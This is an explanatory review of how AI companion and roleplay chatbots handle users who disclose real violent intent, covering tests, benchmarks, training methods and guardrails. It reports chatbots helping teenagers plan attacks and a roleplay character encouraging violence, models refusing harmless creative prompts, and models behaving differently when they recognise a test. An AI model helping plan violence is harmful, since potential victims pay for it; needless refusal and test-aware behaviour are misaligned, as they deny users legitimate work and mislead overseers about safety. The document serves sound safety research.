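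Each supposed teenager hinted at a violent motive, such as through racist remarks or incel slang, and then asked about places to target and weapons to use. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, so Replika and Character.AI were among the eight that usually helped.

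CCDH also looked at whether the chatbots tried to talk the user out of violence, which matters more for a companion. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses and was the only chatbot to do so consistently. My AI usually refused to give the user information but did not reliably discourage the violence.

Character.AI, a roleplay service, was the only chatbot tested that actively encouraged violence, although general assistants were the worst at withholding practical help. Thevergetoday's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports seven cases of encouragement, and in six of them Character.AI also helped with the planning. One character suggested using a gun on the head of a health insurance company. Another told a user who was sick of bullies to beat them up, and added a wink. If the 720 responses were split evenly among the ten chatbots, the seven cases would be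 about one in ten of Character.AI's 72.

Several of the companies told CNN that they had changed their models or safeguards since the test. The figures may therefore be out of date, though later changes don't affect what the researchers found in 2025. Character.AI answered that its characters are fictional and that it displays prominent disclaimers saying so. Those disclaimers don't address the problem the researchers were testing for, because the user had hinted at an attack in the real world and could read that the character was fictional without learning that its suggestion was wrong.

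Gizmodo called the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. With about 72 responses per chatbot, a difference of a few percentage points between two chatbots would mean little, but the gap between 100% help and frequent refusal is far too large to be chance. A bigger limitation for this subject is that the users asked for help, while many disclosures contain no request that a chatbot could refuse.

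The largest survey of roleplay services, Wei, Zhang and Tyson's *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, also used prepared questions. It put a set of 5,000 questions to 100 popular and 100 random characters on each of 16 popular platforms. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for general models, and the characters refused less than 12% of the time. Violence was only one of the 16 categories of questions, so the 65.1% figure doesn't measure how often characters support violence.

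### Whether safer replies spoil the character

Wei and colleagues doubt that platforms should just make every character refuse more often. They give the example of a user who tells Asuka, a famously abrasive anime character, that he feels suicidal. A strictly trained model says it is a harmless AI assistant and can't help. The user objects, "No! You are not a harmless AI assistant, you are Asuka!" A strict filter blocks the message, and the user cancels his subscription. With no safeguards, Asuka tells him to kill himself, which is true to the character and very dangerous.

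The example is a good argument against stock refusals, but it leaves out better options. Asuka could be rude and still tell him to ring someone tonight. The model could also stop playing her, say why, and stay in the conversation. Because the only safe reply in the example is a useless one, the choice between authenticity and safety looks much harsher.

Wei and colleagues propose that platforms document how safe each character is and let users choose the level of safety they want. They found that a character's background story and demographic traits predict whether it is less safe than the platform's average, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). A platform could use these predictions to decide which characters to test first. Letting users choose makes sense for insults or gore, where the user bears most of the risk, but much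 less sense for a disclosure of violent intent, because the person who might be killed has no say in the choice.

There is a little evidence that a harsh character can affect how users treat other people. Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 users before their 14-day main study. One had vented to a character, received increasingly toxic replies and said that the exchange "fueled" their anger. The character stayed on their mind afterwards and made them blunter with people who crossed a line. This is one person's account, and bluntness is far from violence. But venting to the character left the user angrier, which would be a bad outcome for someone who already has a violent plan.

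### What logs, simulations and prepared questions can measure

Logs are the only one of these methods that captures people who may mean what they say, but their samples aren't representative. Moore and colleagues had to rely on people who had come to harm and were willing to share months of private messages. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) uses 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, some of which involved physical aggression. People presumably post chats they find funny, touching or shocking, so that collection can't show how common bad replies are either.

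Simulated users solve the problem of access and let researchers test every app with the same user. But a simulated user can't be talked out of anything unless the design allows it. In Juneja and Lomidze's study, the second copy of the model kept the user on the scenario. When Alex drifted into general gloom in one example, the instructions told him to return to a friend's betrayal and express his "intense anger". Alex would have stayed angry even if Replika had said something that would have calmed a real man, so the study measures what Replika says but not whether it helps.

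Prepared questions are the easiest tests to repeat and compare. They work well for checking whether a chatbot gives away dangerous information, since it can do that in a single reply. They are less useful for testing a companion because they include no relationship, no earlier plot and usually no sign of whether the user is roleplaying.

In Deng and colleagues' study, real users chatted freely, but with GPT-4.1 on a platform the researchers had built to resemble Character.AI. Its violence figures measure how much violence the exchanges contained, not how well the characters handled it. If a user threatened a fictional king, the classifier could flag the exchange whether the character begged the user to stop or cheered.

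Most of these methods also rely on a language model to judge the replies. Ren and Ebrahimi tested 20 models as judges and found that they could be effective at detecting explicit harm but were limited in detecting implicit harm. Encouragement after a violent disclosure is often implicit. "Very wise" contains no violent word, so a judge would need the preceding message to recognize it as encouragement. The harm rates above may therefore be too low for subtle encouragement, even if they are too high where a judge misclassifies fiction as harmful.

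Despite these differences, all the methods show that chatbots go along with users more often than they object. Encouragement was about twice as common as discouragement in the logs, supportive replies outnumbered boundary-setting ones by about 66 to one on Replika, and characters answered nearly nine in ten of the prepared questions. Two of the three comparisons with general models also found companion products less safe. In the third, the CCDH test, two general assistants gave the most help.

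About 15% of Replika's replies were harmful in the simulation, but it gave help in more than half of its responses in the CCDH test. The results probably differ because most exchanges in the simulation were small talk or distress, whereas every response in the CCDH test followed a question about an attack.

All these figures are also becoming outdated. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and most of the assistants that CCDH tested. Character.AI, which three of the studies tested, may not survive its bankruptcy. Newer tests are starting to examine how chatbots respond to grievances instead of requests. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes one, Elevate, in which the Christchurch Call Foundation tested whether 11 chatbots might radicalise a user who confides a grievance.

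### Whether anyone has counted breaks

None of these studies reports how often a companion broke character after a violent disclosure. The nearest figure is the 1.4% of Replika's replies that refused or set a boundary. Juneja and Lomidze's category includes replies in which the companion "clarifies its non-human role", but also refusals and crisis guidance.

Some of those 23 replies were plainly in character. When Alex ignored Replika's objections in a scenario about sexual consent, it told him that it was scared and uncomfortable and wanted to talk. A model speaking as an AI about the real world would not claim to be scared. Replika therefore probably stated clearly that it was an AI in less than 1.4% of its replies, though the labels are too rough for a precise limit.

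The other measures don't separate breaking character from other responses. Moore and colleagues recorded whether a chatbot discouraged violence, but not whether it broke character to do so. In Wei and colleagues' study, a stock refusal would count as safe even though it asks the user nothing and offers no help. An angry, in-character plea from Asuka not to hurt anyone might also count as safe, in which case the results would not distinguish the two.

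No one counted needless breaks from character either. Wei and colleagues describe how a needless refusal harms the user, but their figures cover only unsafe answers and refusals to unsafe questions. An app that interrupted every murder mystery could do very well in all these tests. To find out whether a companion can distinguish a fictional murder from a real plan, researchers would have to test it on both, worded almost identically.

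## Training and testing the behaviour while keeping fiction intact

To respond well to a real threat, a companion has to break character and disagree with the user, and most roleplay training discourages both. Developers therefore have to teach this behaviour deliberately, then check that the model doesn't also interrupt violent fiction, such as a murder mystery.

### How roleplay training discourages breaks

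Developers usually make a roleplay model by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case lines written in a character's voice. This makes the model more likely to write similar lines. If none of the examples show the speaker breaking character, fine-tuning trains the model only to stay in character.

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Meta's Llama 3 8B for each of 95 characters. The models' average roleplay score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, but the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, with the largest drop for villains. Training a model to play a character can therefore weaken behaviour the developer never meant to change, though these figures don't measure how many disclosures of violent intent such models would miss.

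Some developers forbid any break from character. *Deep Persona* (2026) describes a system for simulating people, with a hard constraint against abandoning the role. When a clinician asked a simulated woman called Sarah about suicidal thoughts, she replied, "What kind of question is that?" The paper presents this as a success, which is reasonable because nobody in the exchange was suicidal. A companion company that copied the constraint would remove its product's ability to break character, which it needs when a user reveals violent intent.

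Training on users' votes adds to the problem because it favours agreement. Votes penalise needless breaks in character but almost never penalise missed disclosures of violent intent. A player whose scene the model interrupts can vote the interruption down at once, but a user who hears that his plan is wise may well like the reply, and the person he plans to attack cannot vote on it.

### What changes in a long chat

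A developer would often put the rule about real threats in the opening instructions, which models can follow less closely as a chat grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because they give the opening text less weight as more text follows it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a model that is safe at the first turn can become less safe when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful aim.

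Other evidence suggests the opposite. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play characters such as a vampire and HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually returned to their default behaviour and refused more harmful requests than at the start. In chats about the character, they also refused more harmless ones, so a long chat can reduce harmful compliance while increasing unnecessary refusals.

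Those chats consisted of interview questions or everyday tasks, which are very different from a month of intimate conversation. The subject also seems to matter. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity over up to 15 turns and found that the models moved well away from their default persona in therapy-like conversations, but only slightly in coding and writing. A lonely user confiding in a companion is probably closer to the therapy case. For such users, it seems unwise to rely on a rule in the character card or on the model returning to its default in time.

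### Example dialogues

The simplest remedy is to include breaks in the training examples. A useful set would contain three kinds of conversation:

- A dark scene with no sign of real intent, in which the character carries on.
- An ambiguous scene, in which the model asks one factual question, gets an innocent answer and returns to the line where it stopped.
- A real disclosure, in which the model leaves the story, helps the user reach someone and doesn't resume the plot.

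Most training examples should be dark scenes in which the companion stays in character, because otherwise the model may learn to break character whenever a scene is violent. Some of the examples in which it does break character should have it do so after hundreds of messages. Replika's sample answers against condoning violence worked reasonably well in short contexts, but that is weak evidence that they would work in the fourth week of a roleplayed romance.

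Training examples in which the model says it is an AI may also help keep it safe more generally. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning usually preserved or improved a model's safety when the sample answers stated that it was a language model, whereas roleplay framing usually harmed it. There were exceptions, and the experiments didn't involve companions. A companion can't announce that it is an AI in every reply, but the training examples in which it breaks character could include that statement.

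Zhao and colleagues also offer a way to protect existing safeguards. Their method, SaRFT, compares two versions of the model, one prompted to play the role and one also prompted to be unsafe. For a question *x* and a sample answer *y*, it calculates how much more likely each version is than the original model to give that answer:

- Role score: log(P_role(y | x) / P_original(y | x))
- Unsafe score: log(P_unsafe(y | x) / P_original(y | x))

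If the unsafe score is higher, SaRFT puts the example in a risky subset. It then trains the model to play the character using all the examples, but adds a penalty when the model's behaviour on the risky ones departs from the original model's. With Llama 3, ordinary fine-tuning on ten characters lowered the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 95.1% to 73.0%, while SaRFT lowered it to 87.1%. The roleplay scores were almost the same, at 26.6 and 26.9. SaRFT preserves what the model could already do, so a developer would still need examples to teach it to ask a question and return to the story.

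### Contrasting pairs

A contrasting pair is two conversations that are as alike as possible, except that the user means the violence in only one of them. Suppose a user's knight says he will visit the steward after Thursday's hearing. In the fictional version, the king called a hearing several scenes earlier. In the real version, the user has mentioned his own custody hearing in another chat. The last 20 messages can be identical, so the model has to use the history to tell the two versions apart.

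The real and fictional halves of each pair need matching vocabulary because models can react to single words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) examined small open-weight models that declined harmless requests because of one word. In harmful requests, replacing the word that most strongly triggered refusal also made the models less likely to refuse. If the real half of every pair contained "custody" and the fictional half never did, a model could score perfectly by learning to detect that word.

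Models can be bad at distinguishing risky requests from harmless ones. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 124 pairs of requests, one risky and one harmless. The model complied with both requests in 59 pairs and refused both in 43. It refused the risky request and answered the harmless one in only 22 (17.7%). The requests were not roleplays, and Minerva is a small model. Still, an overall refusal rate would not have shown how rarely it distinguished the two.

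### Penalising both errors

Preference training can use the same pairs. For each conversation, the developer writes one reply that continues the story and one that breaks character. The developer then marks the reply that breaks character as preferred in the version with real intent, and the other as preferred in the fictional version. The two replies should be equally well written, or the model may just learn to prefer better prose.

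In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a score. With the illustrative harms used earlier for the threshold formula, the score could be:

reward = quality − 100 × (missed disclosure) − 1 × (needless question) − 25 × (story needlessly ended)

If training doesn't penalize questions, the model could avoid missing any real violent intent by asking the user about every violent line. The developer already knows which conversations involve real intent, so a judge only has to decide whether the reply broke character.

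Training on pairs may also make the model overestimate the probability of a threat, because half the training conversations contain a real one but very few on an actual service do. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that a conversation contains a real threat, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one comparable conversation in 10,000 on the service contains a real threat, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/9,999), a probability of about 0.09%, which is below even the 1% threshold for a brief question. Developers can correct for this by adding many ordinary dark stories to the training data or by giving errors on fictional examples much more weight.

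### Written principles

No set of examples covers every plot, so developers also train models on written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes a method in which a model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train on the rewritten replies. A principle for companions might be that a character may be cruel within the story but must never approve of a real plan for violence. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution* plays a crucial role in training Claude, but concedes that the model may not always live up to it.

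The same rules can produce opposite failures in different models. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) told three models to play a menacing game character, stay in the role and respect players' safety signals, which in roleplay are often safewords used to stop or soften a scene. Qwen3-32B overrode the signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma4-31B in 62%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73%.

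Those rates come from simulated players whose goals conflicted with the rules, so ordinary players would presumably see fewer failures. Claude's breaks also clustered where players tried to step outside the game, and leaving it with them may sometimes have been right. Still, a developer who tested only one of the models could easily have changed the rules in the wrong direction.

### A guardrail outside the character

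A guardrail model doesn't have to play anyone, so training it to detect threats doesn't make it worse at being a vampire. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested one that works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads each user message with the conversation so far and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others.
2. A reasoning model checks the flagged messages and clears metaphors, academic discussion and past events that pose no current risk.
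3. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chat model instructions for a safe response, and the chat model writes the reply.

Five psychologists rated 662 generated conversations with simulated patients. The system detected 92% of the conversations involving harm to others, and wrongly gave that label to 7% of the rest. With GPT-5-chat, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 62.9% to 88.5%. With the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, it rose from 28.3% to 87.5%, while overreactions increased only from 6.5% to 8.1%. The psychologists' ratings of rapport didn't fall for either model.

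These results are promising, but they come from Sword Health, the company that built the system, and the conversations were about mental health support, with no fictional villains. The system wrongly flagged about 15% of safe conversations overall, and dark roleplay would probably be harder. Guardrails can also score better on simulated text than on text people write. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on synthetic conversations, but Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 on human-written ones, where the score is the chance of ranking a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. The drop isn't inevitable, since Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997.

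### CompanionSafe's test and guardrail

*CompanionSafe*, from October 2026, combines a test of companion models with a guardrail trained on their failures. The test covers 13 categories of harm, divided into 135 specific behaviours. For each category, the researchers created 100 simulated users, each with a matching companion and a short scenario, for a total of 1,300 settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users. Its instructions included the harmful behaviour to try to elicit, which the researchers withheld from the companion model. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the behaviour had appeared.

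Across ten companion models, the average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% at one turn to 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. The share varied even more between models, ranging at seven turns from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. Despite its low overall share, Luna was unsafe in 27% of the conversations about infidelity.

For violence, the test has the same flaw as Juneja and Lomidze's. Its definition of physical aggression includes *simulating* harm to anyone, even a slap, so a companion playing a pirate who hits a rival pirate could fail. The test also has no fictional control in which violence is the right answer.

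The researchers trained the guardrail, CompanionGuard, on conversations that contained an unsafe reply. They cut each conversation just before the first unsafe reply to make a safe example, then added that reply to make an unsafe one. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B on 16,846 examples and kept 857 for testing. For comparison, they trained another version on whole conversations. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

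| Training data | Unsafe examples caught, of 528 | Safe examples wrongly flagged, of 329 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at the first unsafe reply | 390 (73.9%) | 89 (27.1%) | 77.5% |
| Whole conversations | 424 (80.3%) | 151 (45.9%) | 76.9% |

Cutting the conversations prevented 62 false flags but caused 34 more misses. The F1 score hardly changed, so a company choosing between the two versions by that score alone would not know how differently they behave.

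CompanionGuard was much better than existing guardrails at identifying the type of harm. Its F1 score averaged over all categories was 68.3%, against 37.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. It did less well on data from elsewhere, with F1 scores for detecting unsafe conversations of 59.3% on Replika chats that users had posted to Reddit and 42.0% on another set of real companion conversations. It is also designed to judge the character's replies, so it might catch "very wise" but could miss a user's disclosure if the character answered with a harmless remark about the weather. A companion would need something like Sword Health's classifier to check the user's messages.

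### Training compared with a guardrail

A trained model can ask about Thursday's hearing in words that suit the conversation, then go back to playing the squire. But the company has to repeat the training whenever it changes models, and further roleplay training may undo it. A guardrail can cover every character on the service and stay in place when the model changes. It may be the only practical option for a small company that rents its model.

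Checking every message a second time takes a lot of compute, though a lightweight first filter helps. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) passed only suspicious replies to a large model, which cut its use by 97.1% on a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Their detectors look for signs such as an AI claiming emotions or a body, and they left explicit roleplay out of the training data, so an ordinary roleplay character such as a vampire might trigger several detectors at once.

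How the product responds to a flag matters as much as raising it. Ash, a mental health chatbot described in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), shows a crisis banner when a separate classifier confirms a suicide risk, whatever the chatbot is writing. A banner is reliable and quick to build but, like Character.AI's crisis notices, it doesn't stop the character from continuing the roleplay. Sword Health's arrangement, in which a guardrail triggers the intervention and a trained model words it, looks better for a companion. The company should then run a final check on the reply, because the model may not follow its instructions.

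### A test with 200 matched pairs

A fair test needs fictional controls, which CompanionSafe lacks. Researchers could write 200 pairs of chats, each matching a disclosure of real violent intent with a similar statement that is only part of the story. The pairs should vary in genre, the user's tone, chat length and where in the chat the disclosure appears. In many of the chats with real intent, the user should ask for nothing, as Chail did. The test should not reuse any plot from training, even with new names.

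The following result is invented:

| Conversations | Correct response | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real disclosures | Break character | 188 | 12 missed disclosures (6%) |
| 200 fictional partners | Continue the story | 170 | 30 needless breaks (15%) |

A conventional safety score would count only the real disclosures, so this model would score 94%. A model that caught as many disclosures but never interrupted fiction would score the same, and one that broke character in all 400 conversations would score 100%. Overall accuracy is little better as a measure. This model handles 358 of the 400 conversations correctly, or 89.5%, but so would a far more dangerous model that missed 42 disclosures and never interrupted fiction.

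Researchers should therefore publish both error rates, along with the share of pairs in which the model handled both conversations correctly. Here the model did so in between 158 and 170 of the 200 pairs, depending on how far the errors overlap. With 200 conversations of each kind, the 95% ranges are about 3.5–10% for missed disclosures and 11–21% for needless breaks, so a difference of two or three points between models would be little evidence that one is better.

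Testers should also apply the rates to realistic numbers of users. In the earlier example of an app with 25 users who disclose violent intent, a 6% miss rate means one or two misses. If 100,000 other users were writing stories as dark as those in the test, a 15% interruption rate would affect 15,000 of them. It matters whether an interruption is a single question or ends the story, so the results should count the two separately.

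Suppose a guardrail is added to a model that misses 6% of disclosures and breaks character needlessly in 15% of stories. The guardrail misses 8% of disclosures and wrongly flags 7% of stories, roughly as in Sword Health's results, and its errors are independent of the model's. If either can trigger a break, misses fall to 0.06 × 0.08, or about 0.5%, but needless breaks rise to 1 − (0.85 × 0.93), or about 21%. If both have to agree, needless breaks fall to about 1% and misses rise to 13.5%. In practice, both could miss the same calm, coded message, so letting either trigger a break would reduce misses by less than this.

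### Timing, wording, recovery and enjoyment

A break can be correct and still come too late, so researchers should count the messages between the first sufficient sign and the model's response. They can't expect this count to be very precise. Sword Health's classifier first flagged a risk an average of 1.9 turns from the point psychologists chose, and when the psychologists disagreed with each other, their choices also differed by about two turns. Accepting a break within a window of several messages would therefore be fairer than requiring it at one exact message. A break before any sufficient sign should count as needless, even if the user later turns out to be serious.

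The reply's wording needs a separate score because a stock refusal could otherwise pass. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, and 72% were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Reviewers could check whether the reply explains why the story has stopped, addresses the real plan and helps the user contact someone.

Recovery means returning to the story after a harmless answer. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests something similar: after a model refuses, users either clarify that their purpose is innocent or push back without adding information. A test for roleplay companions should include both replies. If the user explains that the king called the hearing, the model should resume the story and remember the plot well enough to continue it, but it shouldn't treat "oh, come on" as an explanation.

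Finally, players should rate the fictional conversations without knowing which model they used. Researchers could ask whether they enjoyed the scene, whether they felt accused, and whether they would continue the story the next day. Enjoyment scores should exclude ratings from users with real plans for violence, because a user who is angry that the companion won't endorse his plan may still have received the right reply.

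### Simulated users and expert reviewers

It would be unethical to wait for 200 people to disclose real plans, so most of the test has to use simulated users. The choice of simulator can greatly change the result. When CompanionSafe tried four models as the user, the average unsafe rate for the same three companions ranged from 5.1% to 18.7%. It chose the simulator that produced the most failures, which makes sense for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

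A simulator also tends to write better dialogue than people do. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tells its simulated users to begin with dull requests, such as help with choosing a font, and to reveal their troubles slowly. Ghate and colleagues added a second model that checked each message for plausibility and had 16% rewritten. Human raters found 87% of the resulting messages acceptably natural. Matched pairs should also be checked to make sure that a reader who sees only the last message can't guess which half is real.

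Threat assessors should decide which half of each pair is real from the chat alone, without knowing the writer's label. If they can't tell, the model shouldn't lose points for failing to either. Such pairs could form a separate group in which the correct response is to ask. The review could follow the method in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where a psychologist and two counsellors independently rated 90 simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. For violence, at least one reviewer should have worked on threats to other people, since expertise in suicide risk doesn't cover everything a threat assessor looks for.

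### How far to trust model judges

Experts can't read every conversation each time a company updates its model, so another model usually does the scoring. Its reliability depends heavily on what it is asked. In CompanionSafe, Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether one specified behaviour had occurred, and its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with people's, with a kappa of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, agreement was 0.80 on whether a user had expressed violent thoughts, but only 0.30 on whether the chatbot had validated violent feelings. Each of those figures rests on just 20 messages.

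An automated judge should be able to tell whether the model broke character. Judging whether it did so kindly or clumsily is much harder, so people should score at least a sample. The judge also needs to see the whole conversation. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which simulated real cases including homicides, the judge saw a description of the case but not the earlier messages, so that previous replies wouldn't influence it. That method wouldn't work for a test whose two halves differ only in their history. Researchers should check the judge separately on real and fictional conversations, since a single agreement figure can hide the judge's tendency to mistake fiction for threats.

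### Models that notice the test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test conversation as more likely to be a test than a random genuine one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at this. A companion test is easy to spot if every chat is short and tidy and ends in a threat.

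Matched pairs give some protection against a model that becomes more cautious when it suspects a test, because it will probably interrupt more of the fictional stories too, raising the second error rate. That won't help if the model can also guess which stories are the controls. Researchers could make the test harder to recognise by inserting the critical messages into long chats from consenting users. A company can also compare how often its model interrupts dark stories in the test and on the live service. If it interrupts them far less often on the service, the test probably underestimates how many disclosures the model misses.

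### Over-refusal and weak villains

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it looks dangerous, and writers already encounter it. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts, again on several further attempts, because its safeguards had classified them as cyber attacks. Fable 5 still had one of the highest average scores in the benchmark, since its writing was good when the filter allowed it.

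A model can also mistake a violent memory for a current emergency. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes a client recounting a past hostage-taking in trauma therapy. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. Tests of a companion should include violent memories as well as fiction, because people who confide in a character will share both.

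Safety training may also make models worse at playing villains. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters and deducted points when they acted out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the largest drop between good but flawed characters and selfish ones who were not yet villains. Models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression. Models with strong safety training did especially badly in these roles.

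This shows a trade-off in existing models, but it doesn't show that a safe companion must play villains badly. Breaking character after a user discloses violent intent is a different skill from playing a gentler character beforehand. SaRFT recovered most of the lost refusals with almost the same roleplay score, although that score measures overlap with sample answers and would not detect a dull performance. GLM-4.6, the best villain in Yi and colleagues' test, was also the best performer overall. Part of the apparent conflict comes from the scoring. If a fidelity judge deducts points when a companion playing a mafia boss stops to ask about a real murder, the developer should remove those conversations from the fidelity score before training on it.

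### Writers' and players' objections

*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports that people who use AI for mental health support felt insulted and watched when the system misread their intentions and refused. One wanted it to "Ask what somebody means" before refusing. This supports having the companion ask a question rather than fully break character at once, but players may feel just as watched if it asks every evening. The model has to remember an innocent answer, and the test should include users who return to the same plot for weeks.

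Writers also object that one response can't suit everybody. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) showed 22 creative writers various refusals of harmless requests and found that their preferences depended on the stage of the work, their beliefs about writing and the role they gave the AI. A novelist might welcome a question while planning a chapter but hate it during the climax. When the signs of violent intent are weak and nothing suggests imminent danger, the model can wait until the scene ends. Users could also choose how it signals that it is stepping outside the story, for example with brackets or a change of typeface.

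Some players would ask for a setting that declares everything they write to be fiction. The company can treat that as evidence but not proof. Most people who choose the setting will be telling the truth, but a user with a real plan can choose it too, or may have chosen it months before he had one.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be about incentives. A missed disclosure can bring a company a lawsuit and bad press, while a thousand spoiled stories lead to some angry posts on Reddit. The company will therefore probably accept too many needless breaks, whatever its stated principles. Publishing the rate of needless breaks beside the rate of missed disclosures would at least let players compare services and back their complaints with evidence. The results would be more convincing if an outside group ran the test and experienced players helped write the fictional half of the cases.
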